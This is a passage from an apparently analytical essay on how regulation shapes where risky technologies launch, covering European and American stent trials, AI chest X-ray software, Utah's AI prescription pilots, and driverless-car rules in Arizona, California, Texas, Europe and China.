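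Trial evidence could also reduce a stent's sales. Johnson & Johnson bought CoStar, a new stent technology, after small studies showed promising results. The large American trial then found CoStar less effective than existing stents, and its share of the European market collapsed.

European doctors learned almost nothing from using the stents themselves, because nobody systematically recorded which stent a patient had received and what happened afterwards. In Grennan and Town's model, only trials reduce uncertainty about a stent's quality, according to this formula (with their estimates rounded):

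uncertainty = 1 / √(29 + 1.6T)

T is the number of months of American-style trials beyond what the EU required. The 29 stands for what doctors already know from experience with other stents and from European testing, and each extra month of trials adds 1.6. The table gives the results, with dollar values scaled so that a typical stent procedure is worth about $5,000 to the patient.

| Testing before sale | Uncertainty about quality | Average shortfall of the chosen stent against expectations |
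|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | $1,096 |
| EU requirements only | 0.19 | $560 |
| 6 months more | 0.16 | $429 |
| 12 months more | 0.14 | $348 |
| 18 months more | 0.13 | $292 |
| 24 months more | 0.12 | $252 |
| 30 months more | 0.11 | $221 |

The first six months of extra trials save patients $131 each on average, and the last six save them $31. Each extra month costs the manufacturer about $1.6 million and delays patients' access to the stent. Grennan and Town estimate that Europe would have done best to require 16 to 17 more months of trials, which would have raised the total value of stents to patients and manufacturers by 4% to 6%. The American rules were statistically indistinguishable from this optimum.

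Europe could manage with lighter rules partly because America had stricter ones. Grennan and Town calculate that the value of stents in Europe would have fallen by 6.4% if the FDA had dropped its extra requirements. When they allowed for the information Europe already got from American trials, the ideal length of extra testing in Europe fell to between 6 and 13 months, and the benefit from it fell by more than half. A lenient country's safety record can therefore depend partly on a strict regulator elsewhere.

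Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors hardly used devices before trial results came out. The stent data are less clear-cut. In an average month, 49% of the stents that European doctors implanted weren't yet on sale in America, and 23% never would be.

Grennan and Town's results are more about effectiveness than safety, because European patients mostly lost out by getting stents that worked less well than others. Europe and the United States both required basic safety checks, and unsafe stents don't seem to have reached the European market, so the study can't show what would happen if a country abolished those checks. The model also measures a stent's value by how often doctors chose it, not by patients' health, although the stents it rated highly tended to have lower rates of repeat procedures.

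A 16-month trial would not be right for every product, either. When Grennan and Town removed the older stents from the model to make the new ones a bigger advance, the ideal trial was usually shorter, because patients with no good alternative lose more by waiting. The largest gains came from learning after launch. If doctors had learned as much from ordinary use as from a trial, at no extra cost, the value of stents would have risen by 15% to 18%.

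### Europe tightens its rules

The EU passed the stricter Medical Device Regulation in 2017 to replace its directive, and applied it from May 2021. Makers of the riskiest devices must now supply clinical data and publish a summary of safety and performance, and devices approved under the old law must qualify again. There are also fewer notified bodies, the organisations that check devices. Hillis, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, count about 40. One consultant quoted by Damkjær and colleagues complained that nobody knows how much clinical evidence is enough.

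If lighter rules had been drawing first launches to Europe, the new regulation should have driven some of them away. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, surveyed manufacturers in 2024 and reported that the choice of the EU as first launch market had fallen by 33% among large companies and 19% among smaller ones.

The association has campaigned to loosen the regulation, and unhappy companies had more reason than satisfied ones to take part in its survey. The pandemic also disrupted trials everywhere during the same years. In 2018 the FDA set a target that, by the end of 2020, more than half of the companies with new technologies for the American market would intend to launch there first or at the same time as elsewhere. Some companies may therefore have moved because America became more attractive. The change is in the direction the launch formula predicts, but its size is uncertain.

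Independent counts of first launches before and after 2021 are hard to find. Of the 139 studies in Damkjær and colleagues' review, only nine looked at approval in the EU, largely because the data aren't public. The review cites an email in which a notified body said it worked on behalf of the manufacturer and considered the clinical data commercially sensitive. The new regulation was supposed to make the data public through a database, EUDAMED, but it was still not fully running in June 2024.

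Urs Muehlematter, Paola Daniore and Kerstin Vokinger compared AI device approvals in the United States and Europe between 2015 and early 2020, before the change. They found 124 devices approved in both places, 80 of them in Europe first. Repeating that count for devices approved since 2021 would show whether Europe has lost its lead, without relying on what companies say about themselves.

It is too early to say whether the new regulation has made devices safer. Many products approved under the old directive can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, so European hospitals still use a mix of devices approved under the old and new rules. More complete reporting will also raise the number of recorded problems, as it did in Britain, even if devices improve.

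### The same X-ray software on two continents

Software that checks chest X-rays for disease usually reaches both markets, but in different forms. Hillis and colleagues compared how many findings, such as a collapsed lung or a fracture, three companies' products could report in early 2024.

| Company | Findings in the EU version | Findings in the US version |
|---|---|---|
| Annalise.ai | 124 | 5 |
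| Lunit | 10 | 2 |
| Qure.ai | 15 | 1 |

Hillis and colleagues illustrate a case in which the underlying algorithm is the same in the US and Europe. The FDA sorts AI devices into narrow categories, some of which set a minimum accuracy, and a company using the 510(k) route must show that its product is equivalent to an earlier one. The EU has no such categories or minimum scores, and judges a product against its maker's claims. Companies can therefore get a long list of findings approved at once more easily in Europe, even under the new regulation.

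The American versions of the Annalise and Lunit products were also limited to triage, or moving urgent scans to the front of the queue. They could flag a scan for suspected fluid around the lung but, unlike the European versions, could not mark where it was on the image. *annalise.ai Announces FDA 510(k) Clearance for Additional CXR Findings* lists five findings for Annalise's American version, including a collapsed lung and free air in the abdomen, which doctors need to know about quickly.

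The American versions have since expanded. In February 2026 the FDA cleared a Qure.ai product that identifies six more types of finding, bringing the company's total to 26, according to *Qure.ai nets six new indications cleared by the FDA* (2026). That total covers all the company's products, so it isn't directly comparable with the single finding of 2024. The new product also draws boxes around suspicious areas, as Imaging Technology News (2026) reported, so the FDA no longer limits Qure.ai to triage. Annalise received another clearance on 3 March 2026, again for triage. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) record shows that the application had arrived 95 days earlier. With a wait that short, American law affects how much the software may do more than when it arrives.

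Nobody knows whether European patients are better or worse off with the longer lists. A product that looks for 124 things can catch a tumour that a radiologist missed, but it can also raise more false alarms. Hillis and colleagues note that both systems approve such software mostly based on old scans, and afterwards look for malfunctions and injuries rather than checking whether it stays accurate. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the software could become less accurate without anyone noticing. The data that would reveal this are much easier to collect than similar data for stents, because a radiologist reads the same image and the software could record every disagreement.

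### AI that acts without a doctor

In all these X-ray products, a radiologist still makes the diagnosis. Software that diagnoses by itself has appeared on both continents. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which analyses photographs of the retina to determine whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist. Its maker already had a CE mark for an earlier version. Europe was ahead on chest X-rays. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which writes the report by itself when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence. The product closest to the skin chatbot in the earlier examples is DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics. In 2025 it received a CE mark in the highest risk class for assessing suspicious moles without a dermatologist.

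On this evidence, Europe has been at least as willing as America to approve autonomous diagnosis. EU data protection law is a separate obstacle, because it gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions (Wellnhofer, 2022, *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*). That right has exceptions, including consent.

The clearest early case for prescriptions is in the US, where in January 2026 Utah let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the programme as the first of its kind approved by a US state. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).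 It excludes controlled substances, and the AI can't start a new treatment or change an existing one.

Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah moved first by waiving its requirements, and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would have let AI prescribe only with both state authorisation and FDA approval, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the state's agreement only after it was made.

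The United States treats two kinds of medical AI in nearly opposite ways. Software that helps a radiologist read an X-ray needs federal clearance for a specific list of findings, while software that renews prescriptions by itself could start with a waiver from one state office. Neither approach is much like the permissive tradition, in which companies don't need permission. Utah's waiver is closer to a pilot zone, because the state negotiated it with one firm for a single use in one place.

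The agreement lets Doctronic remove its doctors in stages. They check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after it does. The system then works alone unless its own rules require a clinician, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). About three months after the launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incident to the office.

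In October 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions. Patients scan their faces with an app, which grades their acne and chooses among eight creams and other skin treatments. Doctors check the first 100 prescriptions in advance and review the next 400 weekly after the app has sent them. After that, they review a sample of at least 10% each month, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the arrangement with the company lasts 12 months, and patients can still sue over physical harm under any law that the state hasn't waived.

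The early results are reassuring but limited. In Doctronic's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They would have refused or changed the other 9%. The company has since claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events. It received 2,317 requests from January to September, and Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Even if 600 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 200.

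## Do driverless cars start where permission is easiest to get?

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while each state decides who or what may drive on its roads. Arizona and California share a federal constitution and most of a regulatory culture, but they have very different rules for driverless taxis. Comparing states therefore separates the effect of a sector's rules from that of regulatory culture better than comparing countries does.

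### What three states require

A company that wants to charge for driverless rides in California needs approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates the cars, and the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, which a company must obtain in that order. Its April 2026 rules require 50,000 miles in each testing phase, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the car is safe. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas, and that the DMV can refuse a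 deployment permit if it thinks the car poses an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

The Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles* requires two documents before a car may run without a driver. One is a plan telling the police how to deal with the car. The other is the company's statement that the car meets federal standards, can obey traffic law, will bring itself to a safe stop if the system fails, and is registered and insured. A company that charges fares also needs an ordinary ride-hailing permit.

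A 2017 Texas law let any company run driverless cars without a permit if the cars were insured, had a recording device and could obey traffic law. The legislature added an authorisation requirement in 2025, and the state has been able to enforce it since 28 May 2026. Companies make much the same declarations as in Arizona. The authorisation is free and never expires, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the department "shall approve" any complete application, so officials cannot refuse a company because they doubt its car.

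| | California | Arizona | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test miles before driverless service | 100,000 | None | None |
| Evidence of safety | Safety case that officials assess | Company's statement | Company's statement |
| Can officials refuse a complete application? | Yes | There is nothing to approve | No |
| When can officials stop an unsafe fleet? | At once, if they find an imminent hazard | After requesting information from the company | After giving the company time to fix the problem |

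The mileage is California's easiest requirement to meet. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would cover the mileage for both phases in 20 days. Satisfying officials takes much longer. CBT News reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, logged more than 13 million test miles in California between 2014 and 2023 and obtained seven approvals before it could charge for driverless rides.

The states differ as much in how they stop a driverless service as in how they let one start. Before Texas can stop a service, it must find that a car has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury, notify the company, and give it a reasonable period to correct the fault. If the company appeals and the state doesn't hold a hearing in time, the company automatically regains its authorisation. Texas also bars its cities from making their own rules on driverless cars. The Arizona Legislature's *2025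 Arizona Revised Statutes* (2025) similarly limits the transport department to one procedure for restricting a car on safety grounds, which starts with a request for information.

### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, with an employee behind the wheel. It refused to apply for a $150 testing permit, arguing that the law covered only cars that could drive without constant human monitoring. On the first day, a taxi's camera filmed one of the Volvos running a red light. A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona.

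Arizona Governor Doug Ducey welcomed Uber's self-driving cars "with open arms and wide open roads". In 2015 he had ordered state agencies to support driverless testing, and Arizona did not require companies to get a special permit for tests with a driver or to report on how the tests went. Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017, but Arizona became a far larger testing site.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the Volvos struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. She was the first pedestrian known to have died after a self-driving car hit her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't write rules, reconstructed the last few seconds before the impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

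The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching several times. Each switch discarded the record of where she had been, so the software could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking and added a one-second delay before hard braking, to stop the car reacting to false alarms. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, and the delay used up most of that time.

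The employee behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its test drivers badly and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. The NTSB traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also noted that Herzberg was impaired by drugs and had crossed outside a crosswalk.

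The NTSB listed Arizona's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing" as the last contributing factor. The NTSB recommended that the state require companies to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive drivers, and have experts evaluate the plan before issuing a permit. Arizona's current statute has no such step. A company that tests with a licensed driver in the car, as Uber did, doesn't have to submit the two documents. The NTSB also wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to make companies' voluntary safety self-assessments compulsory. They are still voluntary, according to Covington, and NHTSA neither approves them nor comments on them.

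It is less clear that California's permit rules would have prevented the crash that killed Herzberg. Uber held a Californian permit by then, and in 2018 the DMV did not examine how a company's software handled pedestrians. It did require a training programme for test drivers and annual reports of how often they had to take over, which might have drawn attention to problems earlier. The case does show that Uber moved its cars to escape a permit requirement, and that the state that received them did not check them.

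Arizona did react quickly after Herzberg died. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days later, but Uber had already stopped its test cars in every city. Liability fell mostly on the driver, Vasquez. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, after Uber had sold its self-driving division, and received three years' probation.

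### Waymo and Cruise accepted California's permits

Waymo is based in Mountain View, California, but its first regular programme of running cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat began in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2017. California didn't accept applications for driverless tests until April 2018. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, but didn't receive permission to charge for them in San Francisco until August 2023.

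Waymo launched away from home, which suggests that the rules mattered. But Phoenix also has wide, dry streets on a grid, while San Francisco has fog, steep hills and far more pedestrians. A cautious company might have begun in Phoenix even if both states had the same law. California's rules probably account for part of the three-year gap, but nobody has worked out how much.

Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM), did the opposite and started in San Francisco, where it was founded. It argued that its cars would learn more on the city's difficult streets than in quiet suburbs. In June 2022 it became the first company with permission to charge for driverless rides in California, and it expanded to Phoenix and Austin later that year. A company can therefore choose to start in a strict state because it is based there and wants experience on its roads.

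Testing also continued in California despite its strict permit rules. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the state in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). In the earlier launch formula, California has a long wait (d) and a high compliance cost (C), but San Francisco and Los Angeles have so many potential customers that launching there was still worthwhile.

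The permits did not prevent a serious failure. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but later admitted in a federal case that it had filed a false report about the crash. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension, and GM ended the robotaxi business in December 2024. California's system depended on the company telling the truth, as Arizona's had in 2018, but it did let officials revoke a permit.

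### Tesla in Texas, and Tesla in California

Tesla has offered rides in both states, but in different forms. In June 2025 it launched in Austin with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis*, 2025). Sarah Eckhardt, a Texas legislator who had worked on the new authorisation law, wanted Tesla to wait until the law took effect (TechYes, *Tesla robotaxi austin texas law regulation safety*), but Tesla went ahead. In January 2026 it began running a few of the cars with no employee inside (CBT News, *Tesla tests driverless robotaxi service in Austin*).

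Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area has used human drivers since it started in July 2025, assisted by Tesla software that needs constant supervision. The utilities commission said at the time that Tesla had neither sought nor received approval to carry passengers in autonomous cars, according to San Jose Inside's *Tesla’s Bay Area Employees-only ‘Robotaxi’ Rollout in Bay Area Has Human Driver*. By early 2026, Tesla still held only the DMV's entry-level permit, for testing with a safety driver, and had not applied for any others, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock*.

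Tesla had reported 562 test miles to California since 2016 and none since 2019, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. Its total is about 0.5% of the mileage the state now requires. A company with Tesla's fleet could drive the rest in weeks, so the mileage requirement can't be what has kept it out. Tesla may object to the safety case and to the public reports that come with testing, or it may doubt that its cars would pass.

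Tesla has applied elsewhere. In 2025 it asked Arizona for permission to operate around Phoenix with and without drivers, according to EVXL's *Tesla Faces Regulatory Delays for Robotaxi Launch in California* (2025). The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) authorised up to 5,000 driverless Teslas in the Las Vegas area in August 2026, compared with up to 1,000 vehicles each for Waymo and Aviari.

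The contrast between Texas and California is good evidence that rules affect the form of a launch, but weaker evidence that they determined where Tesla launched, because the company moved its headquarters to Austin in 2021 and makes cars there.

Easy permission also didn't quickly produce a large fleet. Texas law never required the observers, but Tesla kept one in every car for seven months. EVMagz reports that Tesla certified its own cars and was on the state's list of authorised operators on the first day of enforcement. The register showed 42 Tesla robotaxis and 577 Waymo vehicles in Texas that day, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Waymo had spent nine years satisfying California's requirements, which Tesla had avoided, yet it had 13 times as many cars in Texas. For most of Tesla's first year, its technology or its own caution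 seems to have limited it more than any law.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) reports that Texas had 1,107 Cybercabs on its register by late November, but that riders had spotted only 518 of them. Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's did during one week in October, but Waymo's still drove seven times as many miles as Tesla's nationally, according to Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026).

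### Trucks and an outright ban

Driverless trucks make a clearer comparison because California banned autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds from its roads until April 2026, so a company could not get permission there by waiting longer or spending more. Several companies developing the trucks are based in California, but the state fell well behind Texas and Arizona, which already had rules for them, according to the trade magazine CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Aurora started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025.

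Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the new rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). A truck has to complete a million test miles before commercial driverless service, ten times the requirement for a car. Texas would have attracted truck developers anyway because it has busy freight routes and little snow. Still, robotaxi companies accepted California's demanding permits, while truck companies faced a ban there and had to start elsewhere.

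### How safe are the fleets?

Waymo has published by far the most data. Its public website, the Safety Impact Hub, covered 96 million miles without a human driver up to June 2025. Waymo's researchers took police records of human crashes in the same cities, adjusted them for unreported injuries, and weighted them towards the streets where Waymo drives most. They concluded that Waymo's cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 80% fewer crashes with any injury.

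A study by the insurance company Swiss Re and Waymo used a different measure, liability claims, which insurers pay when their customer is at fault. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury. From a baseline of more than 500,000 claims, the researchers estimated that human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance.

| Fleet | Miles without a driver | Result | Human baseline | Who produced it |
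|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2025 | 96 million | 91% fewer serious-injury crashes, 80% fewer injury crashes | Police records from the same cities | Waymo |
| Waymo, to July 2024 | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims | Insurance claims | Swiss Re and Waymo |
| Tesla Cybercab, first two months | Not published | 8 crashes | None | News reports based on federal filings |

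Waymo has an interest in these results and supplied the mileage for both studies. But companies must report crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check the number of crashes, and the effect is in the same direction with two quite different baselines. It is also too large for a modest error in the baseline to explain. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as the average human driver might have had no deaths over the miles Waymo had driven by June 2025. Nearly all those miles were also on surface streets, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

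Tesla's figures don't allow a comparable estimate. The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*), but that record can't be judged without the mileage. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of the crashes happened during driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, and the two with injuries happened during faster tests with a driver. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, argues that crashes have been rising faster than miles, both for the robotaxis and for the driver-assistance software in customers' cars. Tesla says that drivers using the software have far fewer major collisions than other people, but those drivers supervise the software and choose when to turn it on.

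NHTSA is also considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The agency opened an inquiry into Avride after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. In August 2026, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because its software could change lanes without leaving a safe distance. These cases show that federal officials intervene even in a permissive state, usually after the cars have been on the road for a while.

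### Can anyone compare the states?

No fair comparison of driverless car safety between states exists yet. California collects data on the miles autonomous cars drive there, while the documents Texas and Arizona require don't include mileage. The Goldwater Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, describes Arizona's reporting requirements as minimal and considers this a strength.

Better mileage data would not solve the problem alone, because roads differ. In a made-up example, human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in a dry suburb and six in a crowded city, while a robotaxi company has 0.6 in the suburb and 1.2 in the city. The company's crash rate is twice as high in the city, but that is 80% lower than the rate for local human drivers, compared with 70% lower in the suburb. A table of crashes per mile could therefore make California, the stricter state, look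 worse simply because its robotaxis drive in a crowded city like San Francisco.

The choice of companies makes it harder to tell how state laws affect crashes. Waymo uses largely the same software in every state, so differences between its crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco reflect the cities more than their laws. Tesla has no driverless service in California to compare with the one in Texas. If Texas had more crashes per mile, the reason might be that it admits companies California would refuse, which would be an effect of its law. Measuring that effect would require mileage and crash severity from every operator in Texas, and a baseline for each city.

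### One state's order stops rides in five cities

California's ban on Waymo's freeway service in 2026 tested how far one state's decision can reach. Waymo had suspended freeway rides in May after its cars drove into construction zones, and it recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that the rides returned in late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

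On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the incidents in construction zones had involved no injuries or collisions, but it restricted freeway rides in all its other markets (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). It had been offering freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its service on ordinary streets, which provides more than half a million trips a week, continued everywhere.

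Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV's order covers only California. The DMV had no authority over freeways in Arizona, Florida or Texas. Texas would have found it hard to act as quickly, since it would have had to argue that serious injury was likely and then give Waymo time to respond. People in Austin had no vote on California's stricter rule but still got its benefit and its inconvenience.

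This resembles the Brussels effect, but the cost of separate versions can't explain it. Waymo already chooses which roads its cars may use in each city, and could have kept them on Phoenix freeways at no extra cost. The more likely reason is liability. If a Waymo car had killed a road worker in Phoenix a week after California had declared the same behaviour an imminent hazard, the company would have fared very badly before a jury. NHTSA might also have demanded another recall, which would have covered the whole country.

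Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023 also stopped everywhere after trouble in one state. Approval in one state has less effect on other states. Arizona's acceptance of Waymo in 2017 did not oblige California to do anything, and Texas's acceptance of Tesla hasn't got it a driverless permit in San Francisco. In a country with common courts and heavy news coverage, the strictest state can have a good deal of influence over when a company stops, even if the most lenient one decides where it starts. But it has that influence only over companies that operate there, and Tesla's driverless service does not. Its influence would also be limited if Waymo returned to freeways in Phoenix or Austin before California lifted its order.

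### Europe approves the vehicle first

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards. On the day the Cybercab began commercial service, NHTSA opened its audit of how Tesla had certified it. In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, and the approval is normally valid in every member country. A system that doesn't fit existing rules needs a special exemption, which at first applies only in the country that grants it. Other countries can then accept the exemption, or the EU can vote to extend it to all of them.

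Approval rules affected when Tesla could release its driver-assistance system. Tesla gave "Full Self-Driving" to its first American customers in October 2020 through a software update, without official approval. In Europe it had to submit the system to the Dutch vehicle authority, which was still assessing it five years later. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026, after Germany had called the old name misleading. In the United States it is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The legal category matters here too, because drivers in both places have to watch the road and neither version makes the car a robotaxi.

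Germany was early to legalise driverless cars. Its 2021 law allows them if the federal motor authority has approved the vehicle, the regional authorities have approved the operating area, and a human "technical supervisor" can shut the car down remotely. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. It also makes a company, rather than the person in the seat, responsible for how the car drives. The government planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

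Germany legalised driverless cars early but still has no large robotaxi service. Uber and the Chinese company Momenta opened trial rides to the public in northern Munich on 18 November 2026, six years after Waymo did so in Phoenix. The rides are free, and a safety officer sits in every car. Waymo is still mapping the city and hopes to open there by late 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Chinese Robotaxis Expand Overseas, Face Scrutiny from European Passengers* (2026). Gasgoo attributes the slow pace to vehicle certification, rules on operating zones and data protection law, which covers the faces and number plates the cars record. It also mentions practical obstacles such as trams, cycle lanes and local right-of-way rules.

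A German company did beat American companies to one kind of self-driving car. In May 2022 Mercedes-Benz began selling a system that drives by itself in slow motorway traffic and lets the driver look away until it alerts them to take over. Germany had approved it the previous December under international rules written for such systems. Nevada approved it in January 2023, and California a few months later. Mercedes knew in advance what it had to prove, and it was launching in its home country.

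## How does a state-directed system decide where risky AI starts?

In China, officials first decide that they want robotaxis, then choose places for them and license particular companies. In Texas, by contrast, a company chooses where to run robotaxis, and the state has to authorise it if the paperwork is complete. China's process usually begins with a national goal, and city governments compete to meet it by opening pilot zones and issuing permits. National safety standards tend to come years later, and an accident can suddenly halt deployment before then.

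### National goals and city pilots

In a strategy published in 2020, 11 Chinese ministries and agencies set goals for 2025, according to 段, 王 and colleagues (2023) in *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*, a law firm's note on China's national pilot scheme. They wanted "level 3" cars, which drive themselves but need a human ready to take over, to be mass-produced, and "level 4" cars, which need no human within their permitted conditions, to be used commercially in particular settings. In September 2026 nine central agencies set a goal of large-scale use by 2030, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide its author compiled with the help of language models.

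Goals like these don't specify which streets the cars will use, so cities compete to host them. A city that attracts a robotaxi company can hope for jobs, investment and political credit in Beijing. Wuhan, home of the state-owned carmaker Dongfeng, was among the boldest. In August 2022 it let the internet company Baidu charge for rides in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Baidu started with five cars that ran only in the daytime, in a 13-square-kilometre pilot zone within an economic development district. By 2026 Baidu's service area in Wuhan was 3,000 square kilometres, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

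Cities write many of the rules for automated vehicles themselves. 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）*, a set of draft rules for the city of Xiamen, cites a national framework from 2021 and puts the city's industry, transport and traffic police authorities jointly in charge. Shanghai has a similar arrangement. Under 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, a company moves from road tests to trial trips with people or goods, then to "demonstration operation" as a trial business, and finally to full commercial service.

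The permits go to named firms. Shanghai issued its first eight permits for demonstration operation in July 2025 to recipients including Baidu, its rival Pony.ai and several local taxi companies, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025). Including the local taxi companies may have made political as well as commercial sense, because they might otherwise have opposed the robotaxis.

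National officials were more cautious than Wuhan's. In November 2023 four ministries announced they would select level 3 and level 4 models for a national pilot in restricted areas. 段 and colleagues note that a safety officer had to sit in the driver's seat, although Wuhan had by then allowed empty driver's seats for more than a year. The first approvals under national rules were also slow and modest. Two level 3 models got conditional approval in 2025, according to 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), which reproduces an industry ministry announcement. China got driverless taxis early because cities could permit them as local trials before the country had a standard for selling such cars.

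Competition between cities can also give less experienced companies a place to start. Hello, best known for shared bicycles, began a robotaxi trial in the smaller city of Zhuzhou in August 2025. FintecDaily reports that one of its cars failed to stop immediately after a collision in November, and that a pedestrian ended up under another of its cars in December. The service stopped after the second incident.

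### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

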